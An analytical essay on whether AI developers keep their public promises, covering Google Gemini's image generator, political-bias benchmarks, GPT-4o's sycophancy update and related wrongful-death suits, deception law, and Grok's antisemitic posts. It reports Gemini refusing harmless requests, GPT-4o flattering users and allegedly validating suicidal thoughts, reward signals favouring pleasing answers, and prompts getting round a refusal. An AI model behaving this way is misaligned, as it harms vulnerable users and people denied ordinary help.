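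In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues, against the claim that developers do not rule, that private firms already govern in practice when they set the rules for what people can say, see and find out, and that the public judges them accordingly. He distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns what gave someone the right to choose those objectives and whether the people living under them accept that right, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

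Abiri's evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people a way to publish and organise, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions much as a court would. Abiri thinks such bodies can make the way a company uses its power more acceptable, but cannot justify its having that power at all. The precedent is good but limited, because the platforms lost much public trust and still write most of their own rules. A crisis of legitimacy in his sense therefore need not end with anyone losing power, just as China's leaders kept power after zero COVID.

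Even so, the objection does show that losing customers and losing the accepted right to decide need separate evidence. Cancelled subscriptions, slower sales and bad reviews are signs that a developer is losing customers. It is losing the accepted right to decide when people demand that a regulator, a court or the public take over decisions it used to make. Either can happen without the other. thezvi writes that Anthropic had a rough third quarter in 2026, partly because people disliked several of its models, and its revenue still grew by 45 percent in three months. Users who found those models disappointing were judging a product, and their complaint gave no reason to take decisions away from Anthropic.

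A failure at one developer can also cause others to lose the right to decide. Anthropic warns investors that a serious safety incident at any developer, even one that did not involve Anthropic's models, could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Customers who give up on one developer usually go to another, but doubt about whether private companies should be making these decisions affects all developers, including those that kept their promises.

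## Google's Gemini image generator and the promise of an unbiased model

Google's AI Principles of 2018 listed avoiding "creating or reinforcing unfair bias" among the company's objectives. In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini, its chatbot formerly known as Bard. Three weeks later, Google disabled the tool's ability to generate images of people.

### What Gemini drew and how Google responded

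Gemini sometimes declined to depict white people, according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), and it put women or people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. Images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings caused particular outrage, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Users also found strange written answers, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

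Google paused pictures of people on Thursday, February 22. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible for Google's search and advertising businesses, named two faults. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range is clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

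Raghavan also scaled back the promise from an outcome to a process. "I can't promise that Gemini won't occasionally generate embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results," he wrote, promising only that Google would act whenever it identified a problem.

Four days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff, which Semafor published in full. He wrote that Google had always sought to give people "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information", that people trusted its products for this reason, and that its AI products had to take the same approach. He also announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

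Between the two statements, on Monday, February 26, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed about 4 percent lower. One day's fall is weak evidence of lasting damage, and the shares regained the loss within a month. The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"* predicted that the feature would return in a few weeks, but Google did not announce its return until late August. The new version ran on a newer image model, went first to paying users writing in English, and would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

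### A hundred pictures of chief executives

Google could have fixed both faults and still failed to satisfy everyone, because "unbiased" has several meanings that require different pictures. Suppose a user asks for 100 pictures of chief executives, and women hold 10 percent of such jobs, roughly their share at the largest American companies.

A model that matches present proportions draws 90 men and 10 women, while one that shows the sexes equally draws 50 of each. A model that follows the user's likely intent has to look at the rest of the conversation. If the user is preparing slides for a Korean manufacturer, it might draw 100 Koreans, nearly all of them men.

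People could reasonably object to each set. The first repeats a pattern that past discrimination helped to create, and critics had already attacked OpenAI's image tools for drawing mostly white people in professional roles. The second misrepresents who runs companies today. The third leaves out most of the world, and anyone who sees the pictures without the conversation will wonder why.

No number of women in the set satisfies both standards. Present proportions call for 10 women and equality calls for 50, so the set's errors against the two standards always add up to at least 40. A set with 30 women misses each by 20. "Present proportions" is also ambiguous, because women run a larger share of small firms than of giant ones, and the same question would have to be settled for race, age and disability.

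Raghavan's explanation draws on all three standards. He wanted a range of people in pictures of football players, exactly what the user asked for in requests such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", and accuracy in historical scenes. Those rules are sensible, but they do not determine what Gemini should show when asked for chief executives, because that request is neither historical nor specific. Google could choose a rule for such cases, publish it and promise to follow it. It could keep that promise, but people who prefer another rule would still call the result biased.

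The conflict does not excuse Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers, however. They matched neither historical proportions nor users' likely intent, and few people who favour equal representation would want it in a picture of the German army of the 1940s. Google made an ordinary mistake on a subject where even a careful choice would have drawn complaints.

### A broken promise or a wrong one

Critics differed in whether they would have been content if the tool had worked as Google intended. Those who would have been content were accusing Google of breaking its promise. Fortune (2024) made this accusation when it reported that the company had "effectively betrayed the trust of its users and its own corporate mission". Fortune attributed the idea to Pichai's memo, in which he admitted bias and offence and called Google's mission sacrosanct, but did not write of betrayal.

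Other critics objected to Google's aim. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some accused the company's culture of a "pro-diversity bias". For them, tuning a model to show a range of people was already a bias, and better tuning would have made it worse. Google could satisfy the first group by fixing the model, but satisfying these critics would have required changing its aim, which would have brought back the older complaint about white professionals.

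Semafor's reporter rejected both readings. He thought the affair "isn't really about bias" and called it "a failed attempt at instilling less bias", a technical error in the controls Google had placed on top of the model. Android Central's *Gemini's fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google* similarly blamed haste and too much tuning for diversity. Both are probably right about what caused the pictures, since nobody has shown that Google wanted Black Vikings. But engineers can't test whether a model shows a range of people in the right cases until somebody decides which cases those are, and the second group disputes that decision.

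### From "unbiased" to a score

By late 2025, developers were quantifying their promises of unbiased models, though for political answers rather than images. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on October 9, 2025, begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction."

The test behind it used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn mainly from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, running from an emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, then graded the answers for five faults:

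- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

Scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower scores were better. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote as a guide scored above zero. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones did.

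OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. OpenAI acknowledged that the figure was low partly because few conversations are about politics. If 1 percent of answers were political (an illustrative share), 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI had also tested mainly American English, left out answers that use web search, and used GPT-5 thinking to grade its own answers.

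Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias. The five faults do amount to a working definition, but they mostly concern how a model talks to people. A model could avoid all five and still favor one side in the facts it mentions.

Anthropic took a different approach a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as essays supporting each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

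Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. OpenAI had just presented GPT-5 as its least biased model, but it came second from last on this test by a competitor, Anthropic. Part of the gap may come from the setup, because Anthropic ran Claude with standing instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 without any. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

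Anthropic acknowledged other limits of the test, which covered mostly American politics, judged one answer at a time and gave every topic equal weight. To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 score a sample too, and the two models agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, more than the 85 percent it had seen among human graders. The models could agree and still be wrong, since they may share blind spots. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, so the two models applied different standards of even-handedness.

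Later results have mostly been high. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports scores of 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95 percent for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, mostly on requests to argue for a position. In the Claude app, the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views rose from 59.5 to 75.8 percent.

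The same system card reports a minor result that resembles the Gemini affair. In one test of social bias, a model reads a short passage and answers questions about the people in it. When the passage settled the answer, Opus 5 was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" if the right answer matched a stereotype. In one passage, a family on welfare skipped a parent–teacher conference that a wealthy family attended, and the model did not identify which family ignored its children's education. The test counts that as an error, though a careful person might also hesitate to draw that conclusion from one missed meeting.

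### What a number can protect

A published score makes a developer's promise easier to keep, because the developer chooses the test and can train the model for it. A score of 94 percent also allows for some bad answers, so a single screenshot does not refute it. Google had published no such score for Gemini's images, and users needed only a few prompts to make a case against the promise.

Outsiders can also check a score. Anthropic published its prompts and its grader's instructions, and 11 days after the announcement it corrected one of its figures for Sonnet 4.5 from 28 to 35 percent. Researchers have since reused the 1,350 pairs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) treats its results on them as only directional, because one Claude model graded answers from a model trained on another Claude model's writing, and a grader may favour answers from related models. The same doubt applies,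 less strongly, to Anthropic's scores.

So far, outsiders have mostly challenged developers by putting different questions to their models. The design studio Convovo told models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterms. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent of its answers, while Grok 4.7, from a company that promises a truth-seeking model, chose Republicans in 92 percent. OpenAI replied that the study had used its interface for software developers, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, said simple prompts got round that refusal. The result does not contradict OpenAI's 0.01 percent figure, because very few users make such a demand, but it suggests a lean that users of the ordinary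 product usually do not see.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports more favorable results from another outside test, a study of just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the six models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT was the most neutral. Grok was the exception, on migration, crime and gender. Much of the difference from Convovo's results is probably because Convovo forced a choice, while the Swedish researchers set ordinary writing tasks.

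None of these tests measures whether people feel fairly treated, though Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's researchers admitted that the public probably perceives more bias than they measured. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models and placed more trust in more neutral answers. If trust depends on what users see, a developer can meet its published target and users may still distrust its model.

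### How far the case fits the trap

Google partly based its authority on results. In his memo, Pichai attributed people's trust in Google's products to their unbiased information. This comes close to the link that the first condition requires, but he was explaining why people use Google, not why Google should decide what a fair picture looks like.

Anyone could see that an image of a Black Nazi soldier was wrong, but Google could not prove that it had kept its promise of an unbiased model, even with 100 images of chief executives. The governments Zhao describes are in an easier position because they can at least point to a growth figure when they succeed. Later bias scores give developers something similar, but Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

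There is little sign that success had raised demands on Gemini's image generator. Pichai wrote that "the bar is high for us", and years of reliable search results may explain why, but the tool was three weeks old and had no successes of its own. Earlier failures by other image generators created the pressure that shaped it. Developers have since raised the standard themselves by announcing that each model is less biased than the last.

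The fourth condition fits worst. Google withdrew the feature, rewrote its rules and restored it on its own schedule, much as Beijing dropped zero COVID, and the fall in its shares did not last. Critics who blamed the company's culture came nearest to saying that the wrong people were deciding, and a better model would not satisfy them. Developers have begun to respond to that complaint by consulting people. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* reports that the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. The sessions were meant to show how ChatGPT performs in real conversations, and OpenAI still decided what to change.

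## ChatGPT, flattery and the promise of a safe assistant

Google's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers were public, and most people who saw them agreed that they were wrong. OpenAI's worst failures of 2025 happened in private conversations, and many users liked the answers they got. Some families later blamed such answers for a death. OpenAI had promised an assistant that was both helpful and safe, but the people checking whether it was helpful were not the ones checking whether it was safe.

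### An update that did well in tests

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to give people answers that please them, even when those answers are inaccurate or harm their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model fits its answers to the quirks of the people who judge them, which makes the answers look better without improving them.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

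The sycophancy arose in the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

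An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. Training favours the candid answer when w is below 0.375 and the flattering one when w is above it. The model's behaviour can therefore flip without either signal becoming less accurate. OpenAI's explanation is similar, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

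OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard behaviour tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive test results and user feedback instead, which it later said was the wrong call.

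Another reason the trial with users was a poor safeguard is that it measured approval, as did the new training signal. OpenAI only partly acknowledges this. A test of whether people like the answers cannot show that the model has become too flattering.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon after the withdrawal, said "We fell short" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second post, OpenAI pledged to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when its measurements looked good. Like most such pledges, this one is hard for outsiders to check.

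### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

When OpenAI released a successor to GPT-4o that it presented as better, users who loved GPT-4o were angry and wanted to keep it. Their protest differed from the rising demands Zhao describes, because they refused to accept less than GPT-4o had given them but did not ask for more. GPT-4o's warmth had become part of what they thought they were paying for, much as a benefit becomes an entitlement. Such expectations can still hurt a developer that needs to give users less of what they are used to for safety's sake.

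On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. They wanted a court to hold the company responsible for releasing the model, which some customers had wanted back earlier that month.

Users who press the thumbs-up button judge an answer during the conversation, by whether it felt useful or kind, while parents, clinicians and lawyers judge harm afterwards, often by reading months of messages at once. Askell and colleagues had foreseen a conflict in which a user asks for something dangerous, but an answer from GPT-4o could itself be harmful even when it satisfied the user.

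Users and critics were not completely divided, because users also complained about the flattery in April, and OpenAI thanked them for it. Still, Altman described the conflict in an October post, reproduced in the *First Amended Complaint* filed by the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" to many users without mental health problems. He said the company had since mitigated the serious issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases, and that a new version would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o.

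### Raine v. OpenAI and the later suits

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework. His parents allege that over the following months it became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. He died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update played no part. His parents blame the design of GPT-4o, which they say OpenAI built to be agreeable and to keep people talking. They are suing for product defects, negligence, failure to warn, unfair business practices and wrongful death.

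Much of the Raines' case consists of OpenAI's own words. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. In the Model Spec of May 2024, it told the model instead to give users space to be heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care. The Raines say that OpenAI removed a safeguard to increase engagement. The change also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI's rules still forbade the model to encourage self-harm, and a flat refusal could leave a person in distress without help. A court would have to decide which explanation the company's internal records support.

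OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave GPT-4o 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when each test consisted of a single question. In tests with several rounds of conversation, GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent. The Raines' lawyers also used this lower score, which OpenAI had published in a report on a newer model, as evidence that the perfect score had concealed a danger. Published scores can therefore expose a developer as well as protect it, because a developer that announces an improvement also implies that the model people were using before was worse.

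On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post conceding that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that it was working on the problem. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan that followed a week later. Under the plan, OpenAI would send some conversations showing acute distress to its more careful reasoning models and consult more than 90 physicians in 30 countries.

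In court, OpenAI denied the allegations and said that, as far as anything could be called a cause, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and similar conduct had contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This defence is legally compatible with the earlier apology, since a product can have a weakness and a customer can also misuse it. But it could easily sound like a retreat to people who had heard the apology first.

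Four wrongful-death suits followed in November 2025, and others have since linked ChatGPT to a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a shooting at Florida State University. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three more. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that one concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide and that the other two allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis.

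A suit from later that month draws most closely on OpenAI's published rules. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o coached her to give up her medication before her death in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers compare the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users cannot override, with its guidance on regulated medical advice, which has lower authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they write. This comes closer to Zhao's rising demands than the August protest did, because the lawyers cite OpenAI's ability to enforce one limit as the reason it owed users another.

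OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said that the model was no longer available and that newer models recognise urgent situations better. It had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, a day after she is thought to have died. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* noted that no court had yet ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK reports that the suit joins a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o, and in November 2026 Hindustan Times still listed the Raines' suit among those OpenAI faces. These filings show what the families believe and can partly document, but they do not establish what ChatGPT caused, because plaintiffs choose which messages to include and a suicide rarely has a single cause.

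### OpenAI's figures on people in distress

In late October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often such conversations occur. It described conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare", which is true as a percentage, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that the 0.15 percent whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent came to 1.2 million people a week. Another 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

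These figures do not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because any service with that many users will have many unhappy ones. Some of them may be alive because an answer helped. Altman guessed in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. This was a guess about how many people ChatGPT might have been able to help, and it does not measure how many it harmed.

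OpenAI reported better answers as well. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives test scores from before and after the change:

| Topic of the test | Answers that followed OpenAI's rules, before | After |
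|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |

In these tests, the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 percent on suicide, a 61 percent cut, and from 73 to 8 percent on psychosis, an 89 percent cut. Both cuts fall outside OpenAI's range of 65 to 80 percent, presumably because the range and the scores come from different sets of conversations. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult cases found a smaller improvement. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* reports that they counted 52 percent fewer problematic answers than with GPT-4o.

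A 9 percent failure rate among 1.2 million people a week would mean 108,000 people receiving a poor answer. The true number should be lower if the tests concentrate on hard cases, but it is unlikely to be small. The scores also measure whether answers follow OpenAI's own rules, and the Raines' complaint is partly about those rules, so a model could score 100 percent and still behave in a way they consider dangerous.

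### How a promise becomes a liability

American law lets authorities act against a company for describing its product falsely, even if no rule governs how the product behaves. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

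The Commission built much of American privacy enforcement on this ban. In the late 1990s few federal rules required websites to protect personal data, but many sites had published privacy policies, and the Commission treated each policy as a promise. One early case involved the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality to people who signed up for email reminders about the antidepressant Prozac. In 2001 an employee sent a message that accidentally showed the addresses of 669 subscribers to one another. The Commission still held Lilly to its promise because the company had not taken precautions to match it, and the two sides settled in 2002.

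Such a case typically ends in an order that forbids further misstatements and may require outside assessments for 20 years. Large penalties come when a company violates its order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges of violating it. A company that breaks a promise can therefore lose some freedom to make its own decisions before it pays much money.

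Deception law also encourages vagueness, because courts tolerate general boasts that no sensible buyer would take as fact (known as puffery), while a specific claim can be false. Texas applied this distinction to AI in September 2024, when it settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously wrong invented statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such figure.

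Rates this low are difficult to prove. If a company checks n randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If a company advertises a rate without that kind of evidence, the claim will be easy to attack.

Florida has since brought a deception case against OpenAI and Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, relies on the state's own ban on any "representation, omission, or practice" likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. It accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe, of claiming to test it adequately while undermining that testing, and of failing to warn of dangers, especially to children. Each wilful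 violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, the total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

The statements Florida cites vary in how easily a court could test them. OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" is close to puffery, and OpenAI can point to its spending and staff to support it. Florida tries to make the claim concrete by citing OpenAI's pledge to give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Former employees say the team received 1 to 2 percent. The claim about testing is more vulnerable. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google and compressed months of safety testing into one week. If internal documents confirm this, OpenAI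 will have failed at something it controlled, and the unpredictability of language models will not excuse it.

At the federal level, the Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, in September 2025 to explain how they tested companion-like chatbots for harm to children and what they told users and parents about the risks. The order was for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. At the end of September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Press reports described this as an inquiry into AI safety that began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear from that description whether the inquiry covers the developers' safety claims. A safety inquiry can concern harm that consumers could not avoid, which falls under "unfair", or misleading assurances,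 which fall under "deceptive". Only a case about misleading assurances would be a broken-promise case like Eli Lilly's.

### Growth to 1.2 billion users

A sceptic can reply that none of this hurt OpenAI, because people would have left if each failure had counted as a broken promise. Instead, ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in April 2025 to more than 800 million when it published its figures on distress that October, and to 1.2 billion by September 2026.

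The growth is good evidence that these failures did not drive away many customers. It might even mean that most people never took "safe" as a guarantee. But user numbers cannot measure the harm alleged in the lawsuits, because the people who suffer it are a tiny share of users and some of the complainants were never users. Nor do they show whether people accept the company's right to set the rules, which an earlier section distinguished from its hold on customers. Growth also increases the number of failures. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning stayed at 0.15 percent, 1.8 million of 1.2 billion users would show them each week.

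The plaintiffs' demands are better evidence about authority, because they would take away decisions that OpenAI now makes itself. The Raines want money, but they also want a court to order age checks, parental consent, refusals that users cannot get round, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Florida wants an injunction as well as penalties. The Gemini affair produced few such demands.

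### What the courts change

OpenAI tied its credibility to results more than Google did. At a TED conference in April 2025, an interviewer asked Altman about safety, and he answered, "I would really point to our track record." Altman was offering past performance as the reason to trust OpenAI's judgement, as Zhao's argument requires. He also said that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by releasing them and gathering feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". This remark prepares listeners for failures, but it also makes low stakes part of the promise, and the lawsuits challenge that part.

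The public could check the promise of a safe assistant more easily in some cases than in others. Anyone with an account could notice the flattery, and the update lasted four days. The failures alleged in the Raine case happened over months of private conversation. The family says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and nobody stepped in. His parents learned what ChatGPT had written only after his death, so the check on failures of this kind is a lawsuit filed after the harm has happened.

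Rising demands are easier to see in the Wan case than among GPT-4o's admirers. The admirers defended what they already had, while the lawyers argue from what OpenAI has shown it can do. Whenever OpenAI replies that its newer models are better, it strengthens the lawyers' argument, because people then have reason to ask why the older one was on sale.

The condition that the power-holder has no other basis for its authority fits OpenAI least well, largely because of the law. Zhao's comparison with India depended on courts that can punish a corrupt official without calling the whole state into question. Product liability and deception law similarly turn a broken promise by OpenAI into a dispute with a named plaintiff, a defence and a limited remedy. OpenAI can lose such a dispute and still decide how ChatGPT behaves. An order with an outside monitor would be different, because OpenAI would have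 to share some of those decisions for years.

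## Grok and the promise of a truth-seeking model

The families suing OpenAI can quote years of its statements about safety. Critics of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, have fewer such statements to quote because Musk promoted its chatbot, Grok, mainly as truthful and willing to offend. If people condemn a failing model mainly because its developer broke a promise, they should have criticized xAI less harshly than Google or OpenAI. Grok's failures in July 2025 and January 2026 provide a rough test of this.

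### What Musk offered

xAI's stated mission at its founding was to "understand the true nature of the universe", as Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported. Three months earlier Musk had told Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build "a maximum truth-seeking AI", and had complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He did have a theory of safety. According to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*, he suggested that an AI's own curiosity would make it safer, as opposed to programming it with morality. xAI's *Our Mission* repeats the aim of understanding the universe and names the director of the Center for AI Safety as an adviser, but it does not promise that Grok will be harmless.

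When releasing Grok models, Musk mostly made claims about their ability and candour. When Grok first appeared in November 2023, xAI gave it "a rebellious streak", and Musk marketed it as more likely than its rivals to answer "spicy" questions. He promoted Grok 3 in February 2025 as "scary smart". RNZ (2025) reports that at the launch he called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI", even where the truth was "at odds with what is politically correct". Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) also noted that the team wanted a chatbot that did not have to be politically correct. On July 4, 2025, five days before Grok 4 came out, Musk said xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and users would notice a difference. A year later he said Grok 4.5 was in the same class as Anthropic's Opus models, but faster and cheaper.

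A developer that promises to be politically incorrect can treat some complaints as proof that it has kept its word. An offensive answer is therefore weaker evidence against xAI than it would be against Google, unless the answer is also false or hateful.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Users noticed a different change in Grok from the one Musk had advertised. On July 8, Grok's account on X, the social network Musk also owns, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a Jewish surname as grounds for suspicion. In a reply about floods in Texas that had killed more than 100 people, it named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate".

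xAI traced the posts to an update that went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update had brought back a set of discarded instructions, which changed how Grok read users' posts. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 pm the next day. Musk's first explanation, on July 9, had been that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

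To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included ablations, which involve removing parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI identified. One was an instruction to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post Grok was answering. The last was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. The combination plausibly explains what happened, since a bot told to match the tone of a hateful thread will tend to write hateful replies.

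xAI's apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, called the behaviour "horrific" and gave the company's intent as "helpful and truthful responses". This is close to Anthropic's formula of helpful, honest and harmless, without the last word. xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the language model underneath.

The apology covered the posts but not the aim behind them. The line about offending people was old, but it closely resembled what Musk had been advertising. Grok's current instructions, which xAI had been publishing since an earlier scandal in May, separately told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted this second instruction after the Hitler posts and put it back on July 15.

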